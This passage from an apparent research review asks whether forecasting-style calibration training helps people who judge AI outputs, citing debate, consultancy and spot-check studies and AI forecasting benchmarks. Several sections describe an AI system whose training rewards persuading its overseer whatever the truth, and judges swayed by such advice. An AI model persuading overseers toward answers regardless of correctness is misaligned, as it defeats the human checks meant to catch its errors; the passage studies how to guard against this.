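| Course, working alone, Year 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Team, no course, Year 1 | 4 | 14 |
| Team, no course, Year 2 | 16 | 14 |
| Superforecaster team instead of a trained team, Year 2 | 30 | 18 |

The course helped people working alone about as much in the first week as it did later. The benefit of working in teams took time to appear in Year 1 but not in Year 2, perhaps because most of the Year 2 forecasters were returning and knew the task. The superforecasters' lead was largest at the start.

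The early figures vary widely, though. Among people already in teams, the course's first-week effect ranged from a gain of 14 points in Year 1 to a loss of 4 in Year 2.

Frequent revision would lose most of its value in judging AI outputs, because the overseer has no later news to respond to. The overseer can instead ask for another round of debate or look at the answer again the next day.

### When the source is trying to persuade

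An overseer's main source is often the AI system she is checking, and its training may have rewarded it for convincing people. The journalists a forecaster reads make mistakes, but they do not write to change that forecaster's answer to a particular question.

This makes it risky to follow the course's advice to average estimates from different sources, which works when the sources are honest and their errors differ. Suppose the chemistry reviewer gives an answer a 35% chance of being right and the AI gives it 95%. The average is 65%, so she accepts the answer. If the AI would have given 95% whether or not the answer was right, she should have stayed at 35%.

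Teaching people to be less confident could also make them easier to sway. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* grouped judges by their initial confidence. Among judges who began with the right answer, those with confidence below 40 abandoned it in 41% of consultancies, compared with 27% for those above 70. In debates, the figures were 12% and 13%. The less confident judges may have differed in other ways, such as knowing less about the subject, but the pattern suggests that less confident reviewers need an opposing adviser more than confident ones do.

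Reviewers can also rely on checks whose results do not depend on how well the AI argues. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when such checks are enough. In their example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser checks some of its requirements at random. The AI cannot know which ones she will pick, so a persuasive defence of the schedule does not help it.

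Suppose a bad schedule breaks a tenth of its requirements. One random check then misses the problem 90% of the time, but the chance that 29 checks all miss it is less than 5%. Each additional check also gives the organiser another chance to make a mistake. If she wrongly marks a requirement as broken 2% of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the schedule, a perfect schedule passes all 29 checks only 56% of the time. Zhang and his co-authors prove general limits on both kinds of error, but to use them an organisation has to know how reliably its reviewers carry out each check.

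Suitable checks are harder to find for a chemical explanation than for a timetable. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Saunders and others in which each judge saw a single step of an argument. People's judgments of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. The simulations by Zhang and colleagues used AI models in place of people, so they do not show how well human reviewers would do.

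### Has anyone trained overseers like forecasters?

No published study appears to have given a forecasting course to people who judge AI outputs and then measured their calibration. The closest is probably *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), which calibrated people's confidence in their own predictions as they made decisions with an AI's help. Their confidence then matched their accuracy better, and they used the AI's confidence more rationally. But they relied on the AI more appropriately only in some respects, and their final decisions were not significantly more accurate. The researchers suggest that the training had already improved people's first answers, leaving the AI less to add.

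The novices in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* learned from an AI's probabilities, but they were judging images of cells, not an AI's answers. The course in the later IARPA tournament was more relevant to judging AI outputs because it covered how far to trust statistical models. In the same tournament, Benjamin and colleagues found that skilled forecasters who could see the models' forecasts were more accurate than those who saw only historical data. However, those models extended past trends, such as petrol prices in Nairobi, and offered no arguments that could mislead the forecasters.

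A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could repeat Agarwal's fact-checking experiment, give a random half of the participants the 45-minute course, and add a condition in which the AI argues for its answer. If the course helped only when the AI gave a probability without an argument, that would show it reduces noise but does not protect against persuasion.

### Can AI forecasts check human ones?

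By the summer of 2026, AI systems forecast about as well as professional forecasters. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems, or bots, and hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots cannot copy them. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a gap of 0.26 points for the summer, far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

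Comparisons with superforecasters support the same conclusion, but less directly. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute estimated how they would have done on later questions.

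Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer. *Not So Fast* says Metaculus's professional forecasters lead by a large margin, which no longer fits the 2026 results. Its better argument is that an AI that follows prediction markets will change its forecast whenever the market moves, including when the market overreacts.

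*The copier line* gives some support to that argument. Of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 (84%) scored worse than the market price they had been shown, so a system that repeated the price would have outscored them. None demonstrably beat the price. A reviewer who compares her own probability with a market price and an AI's forecast may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

An AI that is as accurate as a person can still be a useful check if it makes different mistakes. If their errors correlate at 0.5, the average of their estimates has 25% less squared error than either alone. If the person sees the AI's estimate first, the correlation rises and the benefit shrinks, so she should record her own probability beforehand. Adding more AI systems does not help indefinitely. In Wilson's results, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, a much larger gap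 than for the best ten.

All these contests were about events in the world. An AI's probability that its own answer is right is a poor check on that answer, because the mistake that produced the answer can also make the AI confident in it. A different model is a better check, although the leading models share many of their errors.

An independent model could also help where there are few known answers. An organisation could compare its reviewers' probabilities with the model's and look for consistent differences, such as a reviewer whose probabilities are nearly always more extreme than the model's. A difference does not show which of them is wrong, since the reviewer may have information that the model lacks. But the organisation could use these differences to choose cases for an expert to settle, and each settled case would become another test item with a known answer.
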